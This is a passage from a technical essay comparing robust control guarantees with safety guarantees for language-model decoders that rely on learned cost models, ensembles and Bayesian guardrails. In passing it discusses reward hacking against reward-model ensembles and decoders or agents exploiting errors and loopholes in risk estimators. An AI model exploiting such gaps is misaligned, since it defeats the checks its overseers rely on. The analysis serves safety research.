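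$$\det(I-M\Delta)=1-(10)(0.1)\,\delta_1\delta_2=0,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}\delta_1&0\\0&\delta_2\end{pmatrix}$$

At least one of the pump errors must therefore reach 100 per cent. The ordinary small-gain test permits only 10 per cent, because the largest gain of M is 10. The test accounts for an error in which the signal to one pump leaks into the other, which can't happen if the pumps have separate wiring.

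Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced the structured singular value μ to remove this kind of pessimism. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \Delta\text{ has the stated structure and }\det(I-M\Delta)=0\,\}}$$

or as zero if no such Δ exists. Here ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ can amplify a vector. The smallest error that destabilizes the loop has size 1/μ, so 1/μ is the margin. For the two tanks, μ is 1. If the error bounds are scaled so that the largest permitted Δ has size 1, a nominally stable loop is robustly stable exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

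Computing μ exactly can be hard, so engineers usually calculate an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound comes from rescaling the signals to make the largest gain as small as possible. In the two-tank example, rescaling turns both 10 and 0.1 into 1, which is the exact value of μ. An upper bound on μ is enough for a proof because it never overstates the margin. With a single error, as in the original tank, μ is the ordinary gain and the two tests agree.

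### The price of a margin

Setting k = 2 gives a large margin, but the tank responds slowly. The table shows the effect of a higher gain in the true loop, which includes both lags. The middle columns compare deviations in the level with those the same disturbance would cause with the controller off. The last column gives the factor by which the error bound could grow before the small-gain test failed.

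| Gain k | Deviation at 1 rad/s | Deviation at 10 rad/s | Factor by which the error bound could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 111% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 21% | 133% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 200% | 1.2 |
| 15 | 7% | 400% | 1.07 |
| 19 | 5% | 2,000% | 1.01 |

Higher gains suppress slow disturbances better, but at 10 radians per second the controller amplifies disturbances in the true loop by a factor of exactly 20/(20 − k). In the model, the controller reduces disturbances at every frequency. Bode's sensitivity integral explains the difference. If a stable loop has at least two more poles than zeros and no unstable poles in its controller or plant, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others.

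Doyle and Stein conclude from the error bound that feedback can guarantee good performance for the whole set only at frequencies where the relative error is below 100 per cent. Where the error is much larger, the loop gain has to be small. The tank's error passes 100 per cent at about 7 radians per second. A faster controller with a guarantee would need a better model, such as one that included the two lags and left only smaller, faster effects in the uncertainty set.

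The proof can also cover performance requirements. Safonov and Fan recount that Doyle and colleagues treated a limit on the output as if it were another uncertain component, so a test for robust stability could also test for robust performance.

### Sharp limits and gradual loss

Stability is a yes-or-no property, so its guarantee holds in full up to the margin and then fails. The tank eventually settles at k = 19.9 but never does at k = 20.1. A gradual guarantee instead bounds how bad the outcome can be for an error of a given size. The bound on harm from a cost model's squared error is one example.

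Suppose the tank has a leak whose rate is at most δ. In the model, the worst-case gap obeys ė = −ke + δ, so it approaches δ/k. Doubling the maximum leak rate doubles this limit. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability, meaning that the system settles near its target, within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, apply the same idea to safety. They describe the safe states by a function h that is zero or positive on them and negative elsewhere. A control barrier function is an h for which the controller can always keep the system in the safe set. Engineers had used such controllers on cars and flying robots, where small sensing errors or delays led to crossed lane limits and collisions. The usual remedy was to add a buffer, but there was no theory for working out its size. Input-to-state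 safety means that if the disturbance never exceeds δ, a system that starts in the larger set

$$\{x : h(x)+\gamma(\delta)\ge 0\}$$

never leaves it. Here γ is a function that starts at zero and increases with δ, so smaller disturbances allow smaller violations.

In their example, the state x must stay at or below 2 and follows

$$\dot x=-x+x^2(u+d)$$

where u is the command and d the disturbance. Without a disturbance, doing nothing is safe, because x shrinks by itself. With a constant disturbance of 1 and a start at x = 2, the state grows without bound, and under this equation it becomes infinite after about 0.7 units of time. The original proof of safety had no margin at all for that disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames replace u = 0 with u = −x². With h = 2 − x, completing the square then gives

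$$\dot h=x+x^4-x^2d\;\ge\;x-\frac{d^2}{4}$$

and x can never exceed 2 + δ²/4 if it starts below that level. For a disturbance of at most 1, the limit is 2.25. The bound is generous, since at x = 2 the new controller pushes the state back down unless the disturbance exceeds 4.5.

Gradual guarantees can also have sharp limits. Kolathaya and Ames's definition applies only to disturbances below some maximum size. They point out that a guarantee for very large disturbances would be of little interest, because the enlarged set would extend far into unsafe territory. The tank has a different kind of limit. If its leak varies at 10 radians per second, the true level swings by 2δ/(20 − k), which is 0.2δ at k = 10 and 2δ at k = 19, and there is no bound above k = 20. The leak's size does not depend on the controller, but the error from the lags grows with the commands and feeds back through the loop.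 A guarantee that weakens in proportion to one kind of error, such as the leak, may therefore hold only if the loop has enough margin for another, such as the lags.

Current work on robots uses both ideas. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) applies a barrier function designed for a simple model to a different system and adds an explicit margin for the mismatch. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the enlarged safe set for humanoid robots whose commands are subject to bounded disturbances.

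*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested learned models on a plant that had moved away from them. The researchers trained the models with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then lowered the friction and ran 16 new obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second. With friction at 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts, and with a safety filter it was unsafe on none. At 0.70, the counts were seven and one. Safety declined gradually over this range, but 16 layouts are few (the difference at 0.70 had a p-value of 0.07), and the results don't show where a sharp failure might begin.

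### Where uncertainty sets come from

A robust guarantee applies to the real plant only if the plant is in the set of models the proof covers, so the choice of set matters as much as the proof. Some of the set's limits come from physical knowledge, such as a manufacturer's tolerance for a pump or the range of speeds at which an aircraft flies. Others come from frequency tests, in which engineers drive the plant with sine waves, compare its response with the model's, and choose a bound larger than the differences. They can also use system identification, which fits a model to recorded inputs and outputs.

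System identification did not at first produce the sets of models that robust control needed. Smith and Doyle (1992) explain in *Model Validation* that the popular methods attributed all the difference between model and data to additive noise. Such noise cannot destabilize a loop that the model predicts is stable, but an error in the dynamics can. The theorems of robust control apply to the models in the set, and Smith and Doyle add that the theory "makes no statements about the performance or the stability" of the actual plant.

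They therefore proposed testing the set against data. Given a model, a limit on the error Δ, a limit on the noise w and a record of inputs and outputs, the test checks whether any permitted Δ and w together reproduce the record exactly. If none do, the data refute the set. For a large class of models, they reduced a necessary condition for consistency to a quadratic optimization problem. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, developed tractable tests that use measurements over time without first converting them to frequencies.

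A simple case has one input u and one output y:

$$y=(1+\Delta)\,u+w,\qquad |\Delta|\le 0.2,\quad |w|\le 0.05$$

If an input of 1 gives an output of 1.22, the measurement is consistent with the set. Δ = 0.2 with w = 0.02 would produce that output, but so would Δ = 0.17 with w = 0.05, so the measurement can't show which is correct. If an input of 10 gives 12.2, the measurement is inconsistent with the set, because the largest output the set permits is 12.05. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to separate the two kinds of error. They also suggest running the test continuously on a working machine, where a sudden rise in the Δ or w needed to explain the data could reveal a fault.

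Smith and Doyle write that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because an experiment that nobody has run yet might still refute the model set.

Suppose that engineers test the tank at 1, 2 and 3 radians per second, find relative errors of 20, 39 and 56 per cent, and adopt a bound of 60 per cent at all frequencies. Since |T| never exceeds 1 for the modelled tank, the small-gain test certifies every positive k, including k = 100. All three measurements are consistent with the bound, and more tests below 3 radians per second would be too. A single test at 10 radians per second would show an error of 112 per cent and refute the bound.

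An experienced engineer would reject the 60 per cent bound anyway, because physical devices have lags and relative errors grow with frequency. That judgement relies on knowledge of pumps and valves that the three measurements do not contain. An uncertainty set around a learned cost model would need a comparable source of knowledge to justify its limits on outputs that nobody has labelled. A later experiment is less likely to refute a very large set, but fewer controllers pass. If the permitted error for the tank were 120 per cent at every frequency, no positive k would pass the small-gain test, because |T| is always close to 1 for slow signals.

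## Putting an uncertainty set around a learned cost model

A set of cost functions that contains the true harm function c* could protect a decoder the way a set of plants protects the tank controller. Any released answer that stays within budget under every function in the set also stays within budget under c*. The set has to be large enough to contain c* but small enough that the decoder can still release useful answers.

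### Tightening the budget

The simplest set limits how far the cost model can underestimate harm. Suppose that each token has a true cost in the same units as the learned cost, and that

$$c^*_t\le \hat c_t+\varepsilon$$

for every token of every answer the decoder could release. Here ε is a maximum error, whereas in the bound √(Cε²) it was a root mean square. Over T tokens the underestimates add up to at most Tε, so the true total stays within d if the learned total stays within d − Tε.

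InferenceGuard's experiments used a budget of 10 and answers of up to 128 tokens.

| Largest error per token, ε | Allowance, 128ε | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.28 | 8.72 |
| 0.05 | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.08 | 10.24 | None |

Without discounting, no 128-token answer can pass at ε = 0.08 if costs are nonnegative. The discount of 0.999 raises the remaining cost budget slightly, to 4.0 at ε = 0.05 and 0.4 at ε = 0.08.

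The decoder can also apply the allowance token by token, adding ε to every learned cost before it updates the remaining budget. At ε = 0.05, a 20-token refusal then uses only 1 unit of the allowance, but longer answers become harder to certify regardless of their content.

This bound keeps the almost-sure form of the original theorem, whereas √(Cε²) limits only average harm. But it requires the cost model to be accurate everywhere, to a very fine tolerance. In the greeting on PKU-Alignment's model card, the last five token scores averaged about −10, and 0.05 is half a per cent of that. Annotators judge whole answers, so nobody can measure the error per token directly. A decoder that scored only finished answers would subtract ε once instead of 128 times, but it couldn't abandon a bad answer early.

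### A bounded learning error in control

Control engineers have proved theorems of this kind for learned safety functions. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies a filter that permits an action u in state x if a function Q(x, u) is at most zero. A neural network approximates Q, and the proof assumes that the network's error is at most Δ for every state and action in the region of interest.

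The system can exceed its safety limit by at most Δ if the designers compute Q for that limit. If they compute Q for a limit tightened by λ, and Δ is at most λ, the system never exceeds the original limit. Both results assume that the filter always finds an action it can permit, which an inaccurate network might prevent.

To remove that assumption, He and colleagues use a stricter Q, for which some action always has a value of −λ or less. The network scores that action at −λ + Δ or less, so a filter that permits every action scored up to −λ + Δ always permits at least one. Any action it permits has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, so the action is safe if Δ is at most λ/2. The margin λ has to be at least twice the error because the network can score a safe action too high and a dangerous one too low.

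The filters were tested on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, starting from 551 states near the edge of the safe set. The table shows how often the pendulum stayed safe under one learned controller. The quadratic version restricts how Q can depend on the action, which makes the filter's calculation easier.

| Filter | Quadratic version | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
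| Learned Q, no tightening | 70% | 65% |
| Tightened limit | 99% | 82% |
| Stricter Q | 100% | 97% |

He and colleagues attribute the unrestricted network's remaining failures mainly to the optimizer, which did not always find the best action.

Tightening works here because the researchers can justify Δ. They know the pendulum's equations, so they can calculate the correct value of Q at any point, and they did so at about 40,000 points. The pendulum has only two state variables and one action, and Q changes continuously, so an error bound at those points extends to the gaps between them. For text, researchers have no equation that gives c*, even for a single answer.

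### Pessimism instead of accuracy

A safety guarantee needs protection only from underestimates. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, make this point about systems that learn by exploring. Their uncertain model lists a set of possible next states for each action, and the system takes an action only if it can stay safe from every state on the list. The proof assumes that the true next state is listed. They add that safety survives without this assumption if the worst listed state is at least as dangerous as the true one. (Their sentence says "lower", but the inequality below it has the correct direction.)

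For a cost model, the equivalent condition is that ĉ + ε is never below c*. The model could be wrong about every answer and still support a guarantee, as long as it never underestimated the cost by more than ε.

A small increase in pessimism can greatly reduce how much of the safe region an algorithm finds, though. In one simulated task, the algorithm inferred unseen transitions from a limit L on how fast the next state can change as the current state and action change. The true limit was 1.73. With L set to 1.90, which is 10 per cent too high, the algorithm needed only two more rounds of exploration to find the whole feasible zone, the largest set of states and actions from which the system can stay safe. With L set to 2.00, which is 16 per cent too high, it found only 1.1 per cent of the zone.

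### Robust constraints when only the cost is uncertain

Reinforcement learning has a general framework for worst-case guarantees. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, and an optimal policy as one with the best worst-case return over that set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) covers problems in which each safety constraint must hold under the worst transition model in the set.

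These problems are hard partly because the transition model that is worst for the reward may not be worst for the constraint. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, 2025) handles this with an algorithm that reduces the safety cost while the policy violates the constraint and improves the reward otherwise. The algorithm provably finds a policy that satisfies the constraint and comes within η of the best reward after a number of iterations proportional to 1/η².

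All of this treats the cost function as known and the transitions as uncertain. Text generation has the opposite problem, because only the cost is uncertain. With 𝒞 for the set of possible cost functions, the robust constraint on the mean is

$$\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,y_t)\Big]\le d$$

Taking the worst case before averaging can give a different result from taking it after. Suppose that 𝒞 contains two functions. One assigns a cost of 1 to half of the answers and 0 to the rest, and the other does the reverse. The mean cost is 0.5 under either function, so the decoder meets a budget of 0.5. If the decoder took the higher of the two costs for each answer before averaging, the mean would be 1. Taking the worst case after averaging is enough if one of the functions is c*. Taking it before averaging also covers the possibility that each function is correct for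 only some of the answers. The order doesn't matter for an almost-sure constraint, because every answer must fit the budget under every function.

### Ensembles of cost models

Developers can build a set of cost functions by training several cost models and comparing their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining an ensemble of reward models are special cases of one formula. With the signs reversed to suit costs, it reads

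$$\tilde c=\beta\,\log\,\mathbb E\big[e^{c/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the ensemble's scores for one answer. The formula comes from a game in which an adversary may shift weight towards the higher scores but pays a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for doing so. When β is very large, the adversary can change little and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the highest score in the ensemble.

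A common shortcut is to add a multiple of the variance to the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that it matches the formula exactly when the scores follow a normal distribution and the multiple is 1/(2β). The table compares the shortcut with the formula for an answer that eight cost models score at 0 and two score at 10.

| β | Exact formula | Mean plus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
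| 2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 19.8 |

When β is small, the shortcut gives a cost higher than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because they contain too little information to estimate the rest of the distribution. With five models, even the variance is uncertain by about 71 per cent.

Both versions only combine the models' scores. If all ten models give a lethal dose a score of zero, the result is zero for every value of β. The ensemble therefore protects against a harmful answer only if at least one model scores it as harmful.

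An ensemble is useful because models trained on the same data may agree where the data constrain them and differ elsewhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that a reward model's output is largely unconstrained away from the training distribution, where individual networks can produce spuriously high rewards. In a small simulated environment, averaging over five networks lowered these spurious rewards and eliminated the resulting failures.

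The evidence for language models is less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data. Their scores differed on unfamiliar data, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tended to overrate the same top-ranked answers. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. A developer who fine-tunes five cost models from one base model may therefore find that all five miss similar unsafe behavior.

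Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

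$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The judges were wrong on about 32 per cent of items on average, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one item in 25,000. When they all gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time.

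For a safety filter, the number of items that every judge gets wrong matters most. Kohli's nine judges were not assessing harm, although the harm judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also shared many errors. If misses of harm overlapped as much as the errors of Kohli's judges, releasing an answer only when all nine accepted it would reduce the miss rate from 32 to 5 per cent. Independent errors would reduce it much further. The rule could also reject many harmless answers, since at least one judge was wrong on 71 per cent of the items.

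### A posterior over harm hypotheses

An ensemble treats its members as roughly equally plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule as observations arrive, so hypotheses that explain the data better get more weight. Each hypothesis also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail could then reject an action if any hypothesis that remains plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

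The hypotheses are ranked from most to least probable. A hypothesis stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. In this example, four hypotheses are used to assess one answer.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
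| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% |

With α = 0.1 the set contains A and B, and the limit on harm is 2 per cent. With α = 0.05 it also contains C, and the limit is 50 per cent. With α = 0.01 it contains all four, and the limit is 90 per cent. The posterior average is 7 per cent.

The theorem requires the true hypothesis i* to be among those considered, with a prior P(i*) above zero. If α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

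$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{set}}P(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

at every time and for every proposed action. The proof rests on a property of Bayesian updating. When the truth generates the data, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Outside those unlucky cases, the truth always stays in the set. The observations do not have to be independent, so the result applies even when an agent's own choices determine what it sees next.

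Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 steps. Each action gave a random reward, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards. The theorem would give a 95 per cent guarantee only for α below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, which has no such guarantee.

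A real prior would have to cover far more than 1,024 harm hypotheses, so α would have to be much smaller. If the prior leaves out the true hypothesis, the guarantee no longer holds. For independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the observations, and a harmful action may still count as safe under them.

Labels create a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a variable tracks harm with the hypothesis that it tracks *recorded* harm. Both predict the same observations while the records are accurate, so data cannot distinguish between them. Once the records contain errors, the evidence favours the hypothesis that the variable tracks recorded harm.

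The same thing would happen with an incomplete labelling rule. Suppose annotators label answers with wrong drug doses as safe because their rule omits such errors. The correct hypothesis treats those answers as harmful and gives each "safe" label a probability of 0.05, while another hypothesis gives it 0.95. Each label divides the relative weight of the correct hypothesis by 19. Four labels divide it by about 130,000, so the guardrail would drop the correct hypothesis even with α at one in 20,000. The theorem still holds, but the "truth" in it is the process that generated the labels.

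### Failure learned from images

Some robotics researchers also have to train a model to recognize failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag without spilling its contents. Spilling would be very hard to define with an equation, so people label camera images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns from the labels. A second network predicts how close the robot will come to failure after each possible action. A third network compresses the images into a latent state, which the other two networks use as input.

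This arrangement is much like a guardrail that steers a decoder. The filter permits an action only if the action's predicted safety exceeds a small constant ε, which is meant to account for learning errors. The designers choose ε by hand instead of deriving it from a proven bound on those errors. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that neural filters of this kind lack formal guarantees.

They also found that such margins can mislead. A classifier trained on safe/failed labels tends to give almost the same high score to every safe state, and the score then drops abruptly at the boundary, so a state that scores well above ε can still be close to failure. They prove that, under conditions on the robot's dynamics, the safety function changes smoothly if the classifier does, and they add a training penalty for abrupt changes. On the real robot, the rate of safe task completion was 80 per cent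 with their filter and 38 per cent with an earlier filter that switched abruptly between the task controller and a safety controller.

Unlike most tests of text decoders, the robot experiment lets researchers test the filter against actual failures as well as against the classifier's output, because they can see whether the bag spilled.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents filters that let a user state the constraint in words, such as an instruction not to disturb a particular object. The filters reduced violations in simulation and transferred partly to constraints absent from the training data. The paper also tests eleven vision-language models as judges of failure, because many failures do not correspond to a fixed distance. For example, a robot can topple an object indirectly or put a heavy item on a fragile surface without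 crossing any boundary a designer could set in advance.

### Failure measured in the world

The uncertainty about c* largely disappears if developers can define failure by what happens after the output. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) does this for AI agents that act through text. A shopping agent fails if the cart total exceeds the user's budget at checkout, and a driving agent fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the road. A simulator provides the outcome, and reinforcement learning trains a guardrail to predict failures several steps ahead and replace dangerous actions with safer ones.

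In the driving task, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for the best of the general-purpose language models prompted to do the same job. Another comparison isolates the effect of the specification by training a driving policy in the same way with two sources of feedback. The policy succeeded in 82 per cent of runs with feedback from a controller that knew the true state of the road, and in 44 per cent with feedback from a language model judge.

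Predictions can be wrong even when failure is defined exactly. The guardrail flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not avoid a crash. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimated its ability to recover. In the terms used for planning systems, they had removed the specification error, but the guardrail still underestimated the cost.

The method requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation. A cart total is easy to compute, but the effect of medical advice depends on who reads it and what they do next. Their third task shows this difficulty on a small scale. The definition of a crash was exact, but the outcome also depended on a learned model of a person, a language model playing a driver who followed the guardrail's spoken-style advice only when it seemed urgent. Even though the researchers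 supplied the correct manoeuvre, the car reached its goal safely in 53 per cent of runs, up from 43 per cent before the guardrail was trained.

### Where the comparison with control breaks down

Control engineers can extend a measurement to nearby states because they have a meaningful distance between states and a limit on how fast the measured quantity changes with that distance. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration needs some assumption of this kind, since otherwise nothing can be inferred about states outside the known safe zone from data collected inside it. Text has no agreed distance that works this way. Suppose distance is the number of changed tokens and true harm runs from 0 to 1. Changing one token can turn a correct dose into a lethal one, so the limit on how fast harm can change must be 1 per token. Knowing that an answer is harmless then implies only that answers one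 token away have a harm of at most 1, which is already true of every answer on this scale.

Several uncertainty sets need no distance between answers. Ensembles compare scores for the same answer, and a Bayesian posterior compares hypotheses. But both still depend on the networks' training or the choice of prior to extend evidence from labelled answers to unlabelled ones. A smoother latent space doesn't remove this dependence, because the penalty that Nakamura and colleagues use makes the learned function change gradually whether or not true harm does.

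We have nothing comparable to an engineer's knowledge of pumps and valves for bounding a cost model's error on a new kind of answer. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the scores from cost models trained by the original Safe RLHF method depend too much on trigger words and too little on the answer's meaning. If so, a cost model's error could be very large on a harmful answer that avoids those words.

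A defender of the method can reply that engineers' bounds are not certain either, and that a stated value of ε can at least be refuted. As in model invalidation, a single harmful answer that the cost model underestimates by more than ε disproves the bound. Finding no such answer in a random sample supports a weaker, statistical claim. If annotators check 3,000 random base answers and none breaks the bound, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.1 per cent of base answers break it. Steering multiplies that share by at most W, so the limit is 0.7 per cent for the earlier jailbreak filter, where W is 7, and 50 per cent for best-of-500 sampling, where W is 500.

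That last figure also reflects how a decoder's search can select the answers where the cost model's error is largest, whereas the tank's lags stay the same whatever gain the engineers choose. *Helping or Herding?* reports that disagreement between reward models tends to grow as a language model trains against one of them.

As long as c* is in the set, a search that finds the worst point in the set cannot break a robust guarantee, because the proof already allows for the worst case. The bound that Bengio and colleagues prove covers all proposed actions at once, including any that an agent picks because they look safe. Search is dangerous when it finds an answer outside the assumed limits, or when a neural network only approximates the calculation in the proof. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Developers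 can reduce the danger by searching less or by using selection rules such as inference-time pessimism, though this makes the system less helpful.

Enlarging the set makes it more likely to contain c*, but a large enough set rules out every useful answer. At ε = 0.08, the tightened budget rejects all 128-token answers, including harmless ones. A chatbot can usually decline to answer when this happens, but a car approaching an obstacle cannot simply stop generating commands. In the driving experiments by Pandya and colleagues, a guardrail that could only stop had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the crash.

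A fixed refusal also needs no allowance for the cost model's error, because people can read it and judge it directly. But a refusal can harm someone who has taken an overdose and needs an emergency number. Developers could prepare a few fixed responses for such cases and have experts check each one. The decoder would then have more than one safe option when the uncertainty set rules out everything else, but it would still have to select the one the user needs.

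## Whether a proof against a learned specification is a safety guarantee

Nobody has evidence about a cost model's errors comparable to what engineers have about pump failures, so every guarantee that treats a learned score as a measure of harm relies on an unproved premise. Researchers disagree about what such a guarantee is worth. The fullest case for proofs that depend on a model of the world comes from a research programme called guaranteed safe AI.

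### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to.

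"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of building a world model, a safety specification and a verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scale for specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for a complete encoding of everything people might want. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language. At level 3, people write limited properties by hand in a formal language. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks represent concepts that are hard to define.

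A strong proof can accompany a weak specification, as it does in InferenceGuard. The constraint has the form of level 4, since it requires a sum of neural network scores to stay within a budget. But the formula defines harm only through the network, which learned from annotators applying a rule written in English, so in substance the specification is close to level 2. The proof ranks much higher. The top of the verifier scale, level 10, is for proofs short enough for people to read and check, and the central argument of the almost-sure theorem takes a few sentences.

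The world model is even weaker. The text decoders have no model of what happens after someone reads an answer, and anything the cost model has learned about readers is implicit in its training labels, which corresponds to level 0 on the scale for world models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, although people often care about outcomes.

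"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe system as one whose world model covers all future effects relevant to the specification. If the specification is "the score stays below 10", no effect on the world is relevant, so a decoder meets this requirement trivially. The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and a limit on an uncalibrated score doesn't encode them.

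Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the difficulty for text, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They raise the problems of context, borderline cases and over-optimized proxies. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, is more pessimistic about text. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The 2024 paper does include a medical diagnosis agent among its examples, but the agent's specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and someone would still have to express those requirements mathematically.

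### The case for a conditional proof

Defenders of the framework argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions that may be false. Testing, for example, relies on the assumption that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Proofs also rely on assumptions, but anyone writing a proof has to state them, so the fact that proofs have assumptions is no reason to prefer testing.

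This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a proof merely because it is conditional. It is less convincing for a learned specification, because stating an assumption doesn't always make it possible to examine. The assumption "The cost model never underestimates harm by more than ε" is easy to state, but the cost model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues call this lack of interpretability a serious issue for learned reward models. They add that even unlimited data from most sources cannot uniquely identify the underlying reward function.

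They also show how to carry doubt about a model into the conclusion. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 128 steps, this is 88 per cent if ε is 0.001 and 28 per cent if ε is 0.01. The formula requires ε to hold at every step, given no earlier error, and for the policy that actually runs. A cost model's error rate on base outputs therefore can't be used as ε.

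A further argument is that a proof removes one source of failure and shows where any remaining failures must come from. The rate of harm has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, over budget}) + P(\text{harm, within budget})$$

A decoder that provably never exceeds its budget makes the first part zero. If a user then comes to harm, the developers know that the search worked and can examine the cost model, the budget and the labelling rule. The first part can be large, since 71 per cent of the unsteered Alpaca model's answers exceeded InferenceGuard's budget, so enforcing the budget matters a great deal. However, replacing over-budget answers with a refusal would also enforce it, without an elaborate theorem.

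According to Dalrymple and colleagues, probabilistic safety assessment in other safety-critical industries requires developers to state every assumption behind their claim that a system meets the required risk threshold. Regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. The same practice would help with language models. An auditor could read the labelling rule of Dai and colleagues, notice a missing category of harm and object to it. But to find out how the cost model treats a particular kind of answer, the auditor would have to test the model. Repairing a fault would mean collecting labels and retraining, which might change the scores of other answers too.

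### The case against

Critics reply that the unproved premise carries most of the risk. Ammann quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argues that proofs apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. On this view, the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements.

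For a decoder that enforces its budget, the objection is true by construction. The proof establishes nothing about the second part of the equation, which contains all the remaining harm. In the earlier jailbreak example, a guardrail with a miss rate of 17 per cent accepts every released answer, yet 61 per cent of those answers are harmful.

Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that establishes only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees can be enough for a safety proof. Engineers can also run a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. Both remedies are harder to apply to text. A bound needs a justification, which cost models lack, and the monitor needs to observe outcomes. A thermometer shows at once when a machine is too hot, but a chatbot's operator rarely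 learns what a reader did with an answer. Annotators could label a random sample of released answers, but they would find errors only after users had received them.

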